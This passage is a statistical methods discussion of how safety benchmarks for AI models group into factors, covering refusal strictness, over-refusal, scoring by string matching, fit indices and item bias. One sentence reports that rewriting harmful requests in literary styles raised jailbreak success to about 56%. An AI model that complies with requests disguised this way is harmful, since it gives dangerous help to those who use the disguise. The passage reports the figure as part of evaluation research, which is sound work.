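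The argument starts from the baseline model, whose chi-square is 133 × (−ln|R|), where R is the correlation matrix of the eight abilities. Ignoring correlations between separate groups of benchmarks can only lower this value, so the few correlations that the study prints are enough for a minimum. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard have correlations of 0.89, −0.77 and −0.67. AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate at 0.58, and two others, AHB and TruthfulQA, at −0.56. Together these imply a baseline chi-square of at least 430 on 28 degrees of freedom, an excess of about 400. A CFI of 0.97 means that the three-factor model leaves 3% of the excess, or about 12. Its RMSEA is then at least

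√[12 / (7 × 133)] = 0.11

or about 0.10 if the CFI was rounded down from just under 0.975. A correct model would do this badly in only about 1% to 2% of samples. The calculation assumes that the researchers used the standard formulas.

The high RMSEA does not mean that the three-factor model is badly wrong. An ability estimated from hundreds of items is a fairly precise indicator, and with precise indicators a small error in the model can produce a high RMSEA even when the CFI is also high. A table of the residual correlations would help show whether the error matters, but the paper does not include one.

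### Two factors or three

The researchers also used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds what random datasets of the same size usually produce. The version matched to their factor analysis kept three factors, while the version based on principal components kept two.

They then checked the result without the first stage by fitting IRT models with one to four dimensions directly to the responses of the 134 AI models on 5,055 items. They estimated the item parameters on four-fifths of the AI models and calculated how probable the remaining fifth's responses were. The geometric mean probability per response rose from 0.660 with one dimension to 0.674 with two, 0.681 with three and 0.684 with four. Most of the improvement came from the second dimension, though the fourth still helped slightly.

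The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead penalizes a model for each parameter:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

L is the likelihood of the data, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of AI models. A lower BIC is better. A third dimension adds 5,053 parameters, each with a penalty of ln 134 ≈ 4.9, for a total of about 24,700. It lowers −2 ln L by only about 22,600, so BIC is lowest with two dimensions.

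That result is close and depends on the sample size. The improvement in fit grows roughly in proportion to the number of AI models, while the penalty per parameter grows only with the logarithm of that number. With a couple of hundred AI models, BIC might well favour three. BIC is also a severe criterion with so few respondents. On seven of the eight benchmarks it favoured an IRT model in which all items discriminate equally, but the researchers rejected that model because the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold.

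| Criterion | Number of factors or dimensions |
|---|---|
| CFI of at least 0.95 | 3 |
| RMSEA of at most 0.06 | None tested was enough |
| Parallel analysis matched to the factor analysis | 3 |
| Parallel analysis using principal components | 2 |
| BIC on item responses | 2 |
| Prediction of held-out AI models | Still improving slightly at 4 |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say the robust conclusion is that there are at least two abilities, and they list the choice between two and three among the study's limitations. Their abstract is less cautious and presents three interpretable factors. The evidence against a single dimension is very strong, since every conclusive criterion rejects it.

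The item-level check is weaker support for the particular third factor the paper names, because a third dimension in the item responses could be a division within one benchmark rather than a difference between benchmarks. The paper says that the item loadings recover the benchmark-level structure, but it gives loadings only for the one-dimensional model. It also describes the check as a test of whether items depend on more than one ability, but a more direct test would compare the two-stage model, in which each item depends only on its own benchmark's ability, with one that allows exceptions.

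### What the factors contain

The next table sets the factor for each benchmark beside the study's own description of what the benchmark tests and how it is scored.

| Benchmark | Described as testing | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harm refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Harm refusal | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Harm refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness |
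| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness (negative) |
| Do-Not-Answer | Harm refusal | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Harm refusal | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |

Refusal strictness is the best supported of the three factors. Four benchmarks load on it, and OR-Bench-Hard loads negatively because stricter AI models score lower there. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had already found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts across 32 AI models. They also changed strictness directly by instructing AI models to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused around 35% more of the harmful prompts and around 55% more of the harmless ones.

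The trade-off depends on the prompts. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 AI models on instructions to a care robot and found almost no correlation between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones (−0.099). Most AI models refused fewer than 10% of the harmless instructions, which left little variation to correlate. OR-Bench-Hard, by contrast, consists of harmless prompts that several leading AI models had refused. Its negative loading therefore reflects behaviour on borderline requests and may not hold for ordinary ones.

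The other two factors are fragile because each has only two benchmarks. A factor with two indicators mostly represents a single correlation, here 0.52 for truthfulness and 0.58 for contextual harm. Anything that AdvBench and Health-ORSC share, including a detail of their scoring, could produce the third factor.

The groups are also less distinct than their names suggest. Refusal strictness and truthfulness correlate at only 0.01, yet AHB, from the first group, and TruthfulQA, from the second, correlate at −0.56. An exploratory model can fit this correlation with extra loadings, but a confirmatory model that assigned each benchmark to one factor could do so only by changing the correlation between the factors. If the factor correlation stayed near zero, the error for this one pair of benchmarks would push SRMR above 0.08.

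### Reversing one benchmark

Reversing OR-Bench-Hard changes only the sign of its loadings, so it leaves every fit index the same. It makes a large difference to an average. Suppose an evaluator adds up standardized abilities on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The variance of the sum is

3 + 2 × (0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67) = 1.9

With OR-Bench-Hard reversed, the shared differences no longer cancel, and the variance is 3 + 2 × (0.89 + 0.77 + 0.67) = 7.7.

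Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the practical effect of reversing OR-Bench-Hard by choosing 25 items for each AI model and checking how well those items recovered its rank on the full composite. The rank correlation was 0.79 with the original directions and 0.96 with OR-Bench-Hard reversed, the highest of the seven composites they compared. When they used 25 random items to recover ranks on the average of all eight benchmarks, reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any of their methods for choosing better items achieved.

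The reversed composite is more consistent, but it is no longer a safety score, because an AI model that refused every request, however harmless, would score highest. An evaluator who wants to reward both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones should report a separate score for each.

### Scoring method as a rival explanation

Each scoring method in the table appears on only one factor. Language models score all four benchmarks on the first factor. The two on the second use a classifier and a similarity measure. String matching, which searches a reply for stock refusal phrases, scores both benchmarks on the third. The descriptions of content match the factors less well, since the five benchmarks described as testing harm refusal are spread over all three.

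There are 210 ways to divide eight benchmarks into a group of four and two pairs, and only one of them matches the scoring methods. Those odds somewhat overstate the evidence, because the match was noticed after the results were known, and other features of the benchmarks might match too. The match is still a good reason to suspect a method factor, one produced by a shared way of asking or scoring. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mention that judges are imperfect and suggest that lenient scoring may affect some HarmBench items, but they do not discuss whether scoring methods could have produced the factors.

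If two AI models refuse equally often, string matching gives a higher score to the one that always uses stock phrases. These differences in wording could make scores on the two benchmarks correlate even if the underlying refusal rates did not.

String matching can explain the third factor only if both AdvBench and Health-ORSC award the point for refusing, and it is uncertain whether Health-ORSC does. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed *Health-ORSC-Bench* mainly around harmless health questions that resemble harmful ones, so an AI model does well by answering. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that a point always goes to the response the benchmark rewards, which here would mean an answer. But they also describe the benchmark as testing "contextual harm", and its positive correlation with AdvBench is easier to understand if refusals earned the point. If answers earned it, shared wording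 would lower the correlation, and string matching could not explain the factor. If models earned points for refusing harmless questions, the name "contextual harm" is misleading, because the factor partly measures over-refusal.

Evidence on the accuracy of string matching is mixed. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) used Cohen's kappa (0% for chance agreement, 100% for perfect agreement) to compare automatic scoring methods with human judgments. String matching reached 37%, and the fine-tuned language model that the benchmark adopted reached 81%. Half of the test replies were to prompts that had been translated, encoded or otherwise altered, which made the task harder than scoring replies to plain AdvBench requests.

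Cui and colleagues found much closer agreement. String matching differed from GPT-4's judgments by 2.4% for one AI model and 1.2% for another. However, they had first examined 10,000 prompts per AI model to find the phrases each one used. A list compiled for a few AI models from 2024 may work less well for 134 newer ones from dozens of developers.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it does. On their hardest questions, string matching counted only 0.1% of Qwen-Max's replies as refusals, but a language model rated only about 70% of its replies as at least partial answers. Many of the remaining replies may have been polite evasions without a stock refusal phrase. GPT and Claude models had high rates of both refusals and useful answers, which is hard to explain unless string matching counted some useful answers as refusals.

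AdvBench's separation from the other refusal benchmarks also needs explaining. One would expect it to group with HarmBench, because its requests are openly harmful and Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.991 across seven AI models between AdvBench and their own harmful prompts. Its low difficulty is another possible reason that it does not, since easy benchmarks, like easy items, can group together for reasons unrelated to content. The same seven models complied with between 0.4% and 12.7% of AdvBench's requests. AHB is much harder. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, found that rewriting harmful requests in literary and scholarly styles raised the success rate from under 4% to about 56%.

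Scoring is a weaker explanation for the second factor, because Do-Not-Answer uses a classifier and TruthfulQA uses a similarity measure, and the two methods have little in common. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) also found that its classifier ranked six AI models almost exactly as GPT-4 and human annotators did. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected replies from the same AI models again, a median of 25% of TruthfulQA's similarity scores changed, compared with 2.8% of scores for Do-Not-Answer. Random changes would weaken the correlation between the two benchmarks rather than create it, but they are still a reason to score TruthfulQA more carefully before naming a factor after it. *TruthfulQA* (2021) treats human evaluation as the gold standard.

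### How to test the rival explanation

Researchers could test the scoring explanation on the replies that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have already collected. They would first confirm which response earns the point on Health-ORSC. They would then rescore AdvBench and Health-ORSC with the language model that judges HarmBench and repeat the factor analysis. If string matching produced the third factor, AdvBench should move to the refusal strictness factor, and the third factor should shrink or disappear. If the two benchmarks still form a separate factor, scoring is not the main reason for it.

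Using one judge for every benchmark would introduce a new problem, because that judge's leniency would affect all the scores. The researchers should therefore also score HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB by string matching, so that each has two scores from the same replies. If the string-matching scores correlate more strongly with each other than with the language-model scores for the same benchmarks, the scoring method matters more than the content. People would still need to label a sample of the replies, because a disagreement between two automatic scores doesn't show which one is right.

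## Whether a better-fitting nested model has found real structure

Comparing a two-factor model of the eight safety benchmarks with a three-factor model avoids some of the problems with fit-index cutoffs. Both models are fitted to data with the same indicators, respondents and noise, so weak loadings, for example, affect the fit of both. But the comparison only shows which model fits the data better. That model may still be wrong, or may fit better for reasons unrelated to what the benchmarks measure.

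### The chi-square difference test

Two models are nested, as UCLA OARC's *How can I compute a chi-square test for nested models* explains, when they are identical except that one constrains parameters that the other leaves free. In the earlier example with six indicators, the one-factor model's constraint is a correlation of 1 between the factors. To test it, the analyst subtracts the two chi-squares and their degrees of freedom:

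60 − 20 = 40, with 9 − 8 = 1 degree of freedom

If the constraint were true, the difference would average about 1 and exceed 3.84 in 5% of samples. A difference of 40 would occur less than once in a billion samples, so the evaluator rejects the single factor.

The difference test focuses on one restriction, so it detects a second factor more often than the overall chi-square test does. Suppose an evaluator measures 81 AI models on six indicators with loadings of 0.8. If the tendencies to refuse weapons requests and fraud requests correlate at 0.9, the overall test would reject the one-factor model about 35% of the time, compared with about 71% for the difference test.

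In large samples the test, like the overall chi-square, can reject a model over a difference too small to matter. With 4,000 AI models and a true correlation of 0.98 between the two tendencies, the chi-square difference would average about 18. The evaluator would almost always reject the single factor, even though the tendencies are the same for practical purposes. When pass-or-fail items are fitted by weighted least squares, the program has to calculate a corrected difference, because the chi-squares cannot simply be subtracted.

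### The change in CFI and differences between groups

In 2002, Cheung and Rensvold proposed rejecting the constraints if they lower CFI by more than 0.01, a rule that depends less on sample size. In the six-indicator example, CFI falls from 0.979 to 0.913, so an evaluator using this rule would also reject the single factor. With 4,000 AI models and a correlation of 0.98, CFI would fall by only about 0.001, and the evaluator would keep the single factor.

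They designed the rule for tests of measurement invariance, which check whether indicators work the same way in different groups. For example, an evaluator might want to compare AI models with public weights to ones available only through a company's service. The evaluator fits the two-factor model to both groups at once and adds constraints in stages:

| Constraint | Degrees of freedom | What it allows |
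|---|---|---|
| Same pattern of loadings | 16 | Describing both groups with the same factors |
| Equal loadings as well | 20 | Comparing how the factors vary and relate to other variables |
| Equal intercepts as well | 24 | Comparing the groups' average levels on the factors |

An intercept is the score expected from an AI model at a fixed point on the factor. String matching, for example, would miss refusals that don't use stock phrases. AI models that refuse this way would get an intercept that is too low, which would make their average refusal score too low. At each stage, the evaluator checks whether the new constraints raise chi-square significantly or lower CFI by more than 0.01.

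Like CFI itself, the rule depends on the loadings. In the weapons and fraud example with a correlation of 0.9, merging the two factors lowers CFI by 0.024 if the loadings are 0.8 and by 0.005 if they are 0.4. The evaluator would keep both factors in the first case and merge them in the second, although the tendencies are equally distinct in both. Cheung and Rensvold derived the 0.01 limit from simulations in which the groups did not differ, so it limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the rule will detect a difference of any particular size.

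### When the larger model is also wrong

The difference test assumes that the larger model is correct. In the six-indicator example it probably isn't, since the two-factor model failed its own chi-square test. Folk and Savalei (2024), in *Examining the performance of the chi-square difference test*, cite evidence that the test performs poorly when the larger model is misspecified. Some of that evidence comes from Yuan and Bentler (2004), who showed by simulation that a nonsignificant difference does not then justify the smaller model's constraints.

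In a constructed example, an evaluator has three sets of direct harmful requests, about weapons, fraud and drugs, and three sets on the same topics with each request embedded in a longer story. Refusing direct requests and refusing embedded ones are separate tendencies that correlate at 0.9, and each set has a loading of 0.8 on its own tendency. Scores on two sets that measure the same tendency then correlate at 0.64, and scores on two sets that measure different tendencies correlate at 0.576.

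But the two weapons indicators also share something that neither tendency explains, as do the two fraud indicators and the two drugs indicators. Suppose this raises the correlation within each pair to 0.768. The nine correlations between direct and embedded indicators then average (6 × 0.576 + 3 × 0.768) / 9 = 0.64, the same as the correlations within each kind. The two-factor model therefore estimates the correlation between its factors as 1, and the difference test gives no evidence of a second factor, however many AI models the evaluator adds.

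The two-factor model's overall chi-square would reveal the problem, averaging about 140 on 8 degrees of freedom with 200 AI models. An evaluator who reported only the chi-square difference between the models would be hiding this serious misfit. An extra factor can also improve fit by absorbing local dependence unrelated to a second attribute, so an evaluator could wrongly infer a second attribute from the better fit.

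### Why bifactor models tend to win

That second mistake is the main concern about bifactor models. Suppose several groups of items have a factor each, and the factors correlate. One explanation is a higher-order model, in which a general factor influences the narrower factors and reaches the items only through them. For an item with loading λ on a narrower factor, which itself has loading γ on the general factor g,

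x = λγg + λ√(1 − γ²)s + ε

Here s is the part of the narrower factor that g does not explain. The ratio of an item's loading on g to its loading on s is γ/√(1 − γ²), so it must be the same for every item in the group. *On the Distortion of Model Fit* calls this the proportionality constraint. A bifactor model drops the constraint and estimates each item's two loadings separately, so the higher-order model is nested in it. With six groups of five items, the higher-order model has 36 loadings to estimate and the bifactor model has 60.

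Murray and Johnson suspected that these extra loadings absorb small errors of every kind. They simulated three datasets of 500 people each from a higher-order structure based on 21 cognitive tests. In the first dataset the structure held exactly, and the bifactor and higher-order models had identical CFI, RMSEA and SRMR. The second dataset included six residual correlations of 0.1 and three cross-loadings of 0.2, and the third included more of both. The bifactor model fitted better in the second and third datasets, although the true structure was higher-order.

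They drew only one dataset for each condition, so chance could have affected the results. *Are Fit Indices Biased in Favor of Bi-Factor Models* (2015) drew 1,000 samples for each condition and left out the small errors. When the data came from correlated factors, CFI, TLI and RMSEA each identified the correlated-factors model in at least 86% of samples, so bifactor models do not automatically fit best. The indices did much worse when the data came from a higher-order structure. In one such condition with 200 respondents, among the samples where a single model had the best CFI, it was the higher-order model in 18% and the bifactor model in 46%.

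The higher-order result is hard to trust, however. With 800 respondents, the mean RMSEA of a correct model should be close to zero, and it was 0.007 or 0.008 for the correct bifactor and correlated-factors models. For the supposedly correct higher-order model, it was 0.026 in one design and 0.032 in the other. Apparently, either the simulated data did not match that model exactly or the results were reported incorrectly. The study's more useful finding is that every model fitted well whatever the true structure was, with a mean CFI of at least 0.97. An evaluator who tried only one of the three models and checked it against the usual cutoffs would have accepted it.

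*Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* combined the two approaches by simulating correlated factors with minor misspecifications. The fit indices tended to be better for the bifactor model than for the structure that had produced the data. Of the three simulations, this one is probably closest to a real evaluation, where small unmodelled relations between prompts are almost certain.

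Researchers disagree about whether RMSEA and TLI, which adjust for the number of parameters, remove the bias toward models that fit more easily. In 2022, Bader and Moshagen fitted common structures to three million random covariance matrices and found that the number of free parameters explained most of the differences in how easily the models fitted. They concluded that both indices allow a fair comparison. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues, in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, object that the models had different numbers of parameters, so the study could not isolate the effect of how the parameters are arranged.

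Their term "fitting propensity" means a model's ability to fit many different patterns of data, including ones its theory does not predict. For example, with 16 indicators, a model with five correlated factors has 42 free parameters, and so does a bifactor model in which six indicators load only on the general factor. RMSEA makes the same adjustment for complexity in both models, even if one of them can fit far more patterns. Two members of the group had earlier fitted several IRT models to 1,000 sets of random responses. The bifactor model tended strongly to fit these data well, while a one-dimensional model showed very little of this tendency, although it had one more parameter than the bifactor model.

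Random data are a severe test, because real responses are never that disordered. The simulations suggest that the small errors in real data favor the bifactor model over competing models, which is mostly what an evaluator needs to know.

### Six structures for a capability leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues checked this directly on AI models, using data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six structures for the leaderboard's six capability benchmarks on hundreds of random draws of items. They then refitted the structures after shuffling items between benchmarks, keeping the number of items per benchmark the same. If a structure fits well only because the benchmarks measure different abilities, it should fit much worse after the shuffle.

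They also measured how well each structure predicted held-out observations, using the AUC. The AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher chance of passing to a randomly chosen pass than to a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table's parameter counts are for draws of five items per benchmark and cover only loadings and factor correlations. Its RMSEAs come from the current version of the paper, which corrects a transcription error in an earlier one.

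| Structure | Parameters | RMSEA | Held-out AUC | CFI | CFI after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors | 30 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| One general factor | 30 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Higher-order | 36 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Six correlated factors | 45 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Bifactor | 60 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 75 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

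A researcher relying only on difference tests would have chosen the correlated bifactor model, which beat the plain bifactor model in every draw. That result was almost inevitable with thousands of respondents. It means little, because the correlated bifactor model had a CFI of 0.87 even with random labels, higher than any other structure achieved with the true ones. Most of its advantage therefore has nothing to do with the benchmarks.

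The plain bifactor model looks better by this standard. With the true labels, its CFI was 0.083 higher than that of a single general factor, and with random labels it was 0.037 higher, so the true labels account for a little over half of its advantage. Its RMSEA rose from 0.049 to 0.058 when the labels were shuffled, almost the same as the single factor's 0.059. This supports Bader and Moshagen's view that RMSEA compensates for the extra parameters. But TLI, which also adjusts for them, was still better for the shuffled bifactor model than for the single factor (0.78 against 0.75), and RMSEA did not compensate for the extra parameters in the correlated version.

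Random labels can leave some real structure in place. For example, a random group of five items may include two that share an answer format, and a flexible model can pick that up. Hardy and colleagues conclude that something in the responses spans the benchmarks, such as shared features of the evaluation. The good fit after shuffling reflects both the model's flexibility and structure that the benchmark names do not describe.

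The AUC for held-out predictions barely tests what a factor structure assumes about relations between benchmarks. An AI model's results on other mathematics items, for example, are usually enough to predict whether it will pass a given mathematics item. A structure with six unrelated factors matched the bifactor model's AUC of 0.95, even though unrelated factors wrongly imply that AI models good at mathematics are no better than others at general knowledge.

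The low AUCs of 0.73 and 0.77 are also suspicious. They seem more likely to come from a problem in how the program estimated or scored the correlated factors than from overfitting, which Hardy and colleagues designed the held-out test to expose. With five items per benchmark, the correlated-factors model has only nine more parameters than the higher-order model. With thousands of respondents, nine extra parameters should not lower the AUC from 0.94 to 0.73. Under one of the two estimation methods, the two models also had the same average prediction error (0.25) but AUCs of 0.55 and 0.89. The shuffling control is therefore a better reason than the low AUCs to distrust the correlated bifactor model.

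Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor model because it balances fit, prediction, simplicity and ease of interpretation. They acknowledge that in human data such models are known to exaggerate general factors and absorb local dependence, and that nobody has studied whether this also happens with AI models. On held-out data, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85. Of the six specific factors, those for IFEval and the mathematics benchmark had reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.62. The other four were measured poorly, with reliabilities below 0.3, so the bifactor model gives little information about what those benchmarks measure beyond general capability.

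The comparison rules out the two simplest structures. The benchmarks are strongly related, and a single factor misses some variation that depends on which benchmark an item comes from. The choice among the remaining structures is much less certain, and none of them reached a CFI of 0.90.

### How many dimensions HarmBench has

Stewart and colleagues examined in their HarmBench audit whether refusal is a single attribute, which a capability leaderboard does not show. They compared a one-factor model with a three-factor model, which had separate factors for standard requests (199 direct ones), contextual requests (99 within a longer scenario) and copyright requests (100 for protected text). They also tried a model with seven factors based on the type of harm.

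They tested each model on a hidden 20% of the responses, in five random splits. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual response. The table converts log-loss into a typical probability, e^(−log-loss).

| Model | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter | 0.470 | 62.5% |
| One dimension, equal discriminations | 0.330 | 71.9% |
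| One dimension, with a guessing parameter | 0.322 | 72.5% |
| Two to ten unnamed dimensions | 0.282 to 0.287 | About 75% |
| Three named factors, equal discriminations | 0.263 | 76.9% |
| Three named factors, two-parameter | 0.258 | 77.3% |
| Seven named factors, two-parameter | 0.255 | 77.5% |

The model with three named factors predicted better than the best one-dimensional model in all five splits, with fewer parameters (1,039 versus 1,275). A seven-factor model predicted slightly better than the three-factor model, but BIC and AIC, a similar criterion with a milder penalty, favoured three factors.

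The first row is not a credible measure of how well one dimension can fit the data. A two-parameter model includes the equal-discrimination model as a special case, so it should fit the training responses at least as well. Judging by the published AICs, it fitted them much worse, so the program did not find its best solution. The unnamed three-dimensional model has the same problem when compared with the model with three named factors. It is therefore hard to know how well the best one-dimensional model would fit. The most reliable comparison is probably between the two models with equal discriminations, which are simpler to estimate. In that comparison, using three factors lowered the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263, about as much as in the main comparison.

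The test also hid individual responses rather than whole AI models, so the program had about 80% of each AI model's responses to learn from when it predicted the hidden ones. The result therefore shows that the three kinds of request help predict missing responses from AI models already in the sample, but not that the structure would hold for a new AI model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the harder test on their eight benchmarks by hiding a fifth of the AI models.

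Copyright requests account for much of the difference, probably because they also depend on what an AI model has memorised. Stewart and colleagues removed them and compared a single dimension with separate dimensions for standard and contextual requests. Two dimensions still predicted better in every split, but log-loss fell by only 0.015 (from 0.293 to 0.278), compared with 0.064 in the full analysis. The typical probability rose from 74.6% to 75.7%.

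A gain of this size is evidence of some difference between standard and contextual requests, but Stewart and colleagues say it does not establish two distinct constructs. Contextual requests are longer and share a format, so AI models that handle long prompts well may do better on all of them, regardless of how strongly they tend to avoid harm. An evaluator could reasonably report copyright separately and combine standard and contextual requests, especially if the decision does not depend on the difference between them.

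### The same ability but different items passed

Stewart and colleagues also tested HarmBench for differential item functioning (DIF), the item-level counterpart of unequal loadings or intercepts. They compared 21 AI models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic, too few for the staged tests of invariance.

They used the Mantel-Haenszel method, which sorts the AI models into bands of similar estimated ability and compares the developers within each band. For each item it calculates

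α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

In each band, A and B are the numbers of passes and failures for one developer, C and D are those for the other, and N is the total of all four. The sums are over all bands. If 6 of 8 OpenAI models in a band pass an item and 2 of 4 Anthropic models do, the odds of passing are 3 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 1 for Anthropic, so that band alone gives α = 3. An α of 1 means no difference. To set a cutoff, the researchers simulated 5,000 tables of responses without DIF and recorded the largest value in each. They chose the cutoff so that no item would be flagged in 95% of such tables.

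The number of flagged items fell from 13 to 1 when AI models were matched separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability instead of on a single HarmBench ability.

We would expect this if the single score mixes several tendencies. Suppose one developer's AI models are better at refusing copyright requests and the other's are better at refusing contextual ones. Two models with the same total score, one from each developer, will then differ on both kinds of request, and many items will look biased even though each works properly for its own kind.

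But the fall from 13 to 1 overstates how completely the differences disappear. With a looser cutoff, the number of flagged items fell from 94 to 50, when about 20 of the 398 items should be flagged by chance. The separate ability estimates can also hide real differences. If a developer trains its AI models specifically to refuse copyright requests, the models' estimated copyright ability rises, and matching on that ability removes the effect of the training.

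OpenAI models passed 87% of the items on average and Anthropic models 89%, so a typical item has only about four failures among the 32 AI models, spread over three bands. With so few failures, the test will miss many real differences. It can also produce false flags, because AI models from one developer resemble one another in ways the simulation ignores.

A second comparison shows that two groups can differ in average safety without DIF. AI models available only through a company's service passed 78% of the items, and those with more or less open weights passed 51%. The analysis flagged no items for DIF between these groups, even with the single score. The gap in their averages is therefore consistent with a difference in overall refusal rather than a few items that favour one group.

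### Models that fit identically

Some rival structures imply the same covariances, so no fit index, difference test or held-out prediction based on those covariances can distinguish them. In the six-indicator example, the model with two correlated factors fits equally well whether a tendency to refuse harmful requests reduces the tendency to answer harmless ones, the influence runs the other way, or a third tendency affects both. *Are Fit Indices Biased in Favor of Bi-Factor Models* cites a similar proof by Yung and colleagues that a higher-order model is equivalent to a bifactor model if its general factor may also affect the items directly.

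The HarmBench result has this kind of ambiguity. In the three-factor model of Stewart and colleagues, the standard and contextual factors correlate at 0.785, standard and copyright at 0.451, and contextual and copyright at 0.603. Suppose that a general tendency to refuse influences all three factors and is the only reason they correlate. Each correlation is then the product of two loadings on the general tendency, so the loadings can be calculated directly:

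- Standard: √(0.785 × 0.451 / 0.603) = 0.77
- Contextual: √(0.785 × 0.603 / 0.451) = 1.02
- Copyright: √(0.451 × 0.603 / 0.785) = 0.59

These three loadings reproduce the three correlations exactly. The higher-order model would therefore predict the hidden responses as well as the model with three correlated factors, and comparing it with the one-dimensional model would give the same result.

The contextual loading of 1.02 is slightly improper, because the general tendency would explain 1.05 of a standardized factor whose variance is 1, leaving a negative remainder. This is a weak objection to the higher-order model. If the correlation between the standard and copyright factors were 0.473 instead of 0.451, the contextual loading would be exactly 1. With 81 AI models, the sampling error in a correlation of that size is several times larger than this difference. If the loading were exactly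 1, the general tendency would be the same thing as the contextual factor, and nothing in the responses could distinguish them.

Stewart and colleagues are thus right that one dimension does not account for the HarmBench responses, but a general refusal trait could still be one influence on the items among others. With the contextual loading set to 1, such a trait would explain about 82% of the variance in a total score that weights the three factors by their numbers of items, if we assume that the factors contribute equally per item and ignore random error. That might be enough for an evaluator who wants to rank AI models roughly by their readiness to refuse, but one who wants to know whether a model refuses direct requests for dangerous help should use the standard items alone.

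Three correlations cannot test the general trait, because three loadings will reproduce almost any set of three positive correlations. The seven-factor model can test it, because a general trait would have to reproduce 21 correlations between factors with only 7 loadings, which leaves 14 restrictions that the data could contradict. Stewart and colleagues report that the correlations among the six kinds of harm other than copyright mostly lie between 0.65 and 0.85, and that copyright correlates with the others at 0.34 to 0.64. A general trait with a weaker influence on copyright could produce that pattern, but so could several overlapping tendencies, and the ranges alone do not show which fits better. Researchers could test the general trait by fitting a higher-order model to the same responses, which are already public.

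## Who counts as a respondent and what poor fit means

Chi-square, RMSEA and CFI all depend on the number of respondents, N, and their formulas assume that each respondent is a separate draw from some population. Surveys of people can usually meet this assumption easily, but in an evaluation of AI models, the analyst has to decide what counts as a respondent. The table of scores looks the same whether its rows are different models, repeated runs of one model, versions from one developer, characters that a model plays, or people who rate a chatbot. The choice affects how much evidence the table contains and what its factors describe.

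### Why repeated runs are not extra respondents

Suppose an evaluator puts the same questions to 17 AI models ten times each and gives every run its own row. A score then has two parts:

x = b + w

Here b is the AI model's typical score, which is the same in all its runs, and w is one run's departure from it. The covariance of two indicators across all 170 rows is the covariance of the typical scores plus the covariance of the departures, and these two parts can be very different. Across AI models, refusing weapons requests might correlate at 0.8 with refusing fraud requests, because some developers train for refusal more than others. Across runs of one AI model, the correlation might be zero, because only the random choice of words changes. If typical scores account for 60% of the variance in each indicator, the correlation across all rows is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is neither the correlation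 across AI models nor the correlation across runs of one model.

If the evaluator asks each question in a separate conversation, the departures can be related only by chance. The AI model has no memory of its other answers, so putting its third answer to one question in the same row as its third answer to another is arbitrary. All the real covariance must then come from differences between only 17 AI models.

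The 170 rows therefore contain less evidence than 170 separate AI models would. Let ρ be the share of each indicator's variance that lies between AI models, and R the number of runs of each. If the departures are unrelated, the correlation between two unrelated indicators has about as much sampling error as it would with

N / [1 + (R − 1)ρ²]

independent rows. If every run repeats the same answers, ρ is 1 and the 170 rows are worth 17. If ρ is 0.8, they are worth about 25. Raising the number of runs from 10 to 100 would then give 1,700 rows, but these would be worth only about 26.

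Counting runs as respondents can also make a correct factor model appear to fit badly. A correct model's chi-square should average its degrees of freedom, but the extra sampling error multiplies that average by roughly 1 + (R − 1)ρ², where ρ now refers to the part of each indicator that the factors don't explain. With ten runs and a ρ of 0.7, chi-square averages about 5.4 times the degrees of freedom. In a table of 170 rows, that gives an RMSEA of about 0.16.

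Repeating questions still helps, because the average of ten runs is a more precise score than a single run. The evaluator can put those averages in a table with one row per AI model, or fit a multilevel factor model, which estimates one covariance matrix for AI models and another for runs. Either way, the evaluator needs many AI models to learn how they differ.

### Entries from the same contributor

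AI models can also be too closely related to count as separate respondents. Hardy and colleagues note that many of the 4,000 or so entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are further-trained, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. They warn that treating these entries as separate respondents makes results look more precise than they are and biases the estimated structure toward the largest families of related models.

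They measured part of the problem by dividing the variance in benchmark scores among several sources. The contributor accounted for 8.6% of it, the AI model's architecture for 4.2%, and how the model had been tuned or deployed for 1.9%. After they controlled for model size, the contributor's share was 7.8%. "Contributor" is a grouping from the leaderboard's records that combines who submitted an entry, how well it was documented, and unrecorded differences in training, so the figure does not measure the effect of a person or company.

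The contributor's 8.6% share of the variance understates how much contributors matter for comparing AI models, because 43% of the variance comes from some benchmarks being harder than others. Benchmark difficulty affects every AI model equally, so it cannot change a ranking. When it is excluded, the contributor's share of the remaining variance is about 15%.

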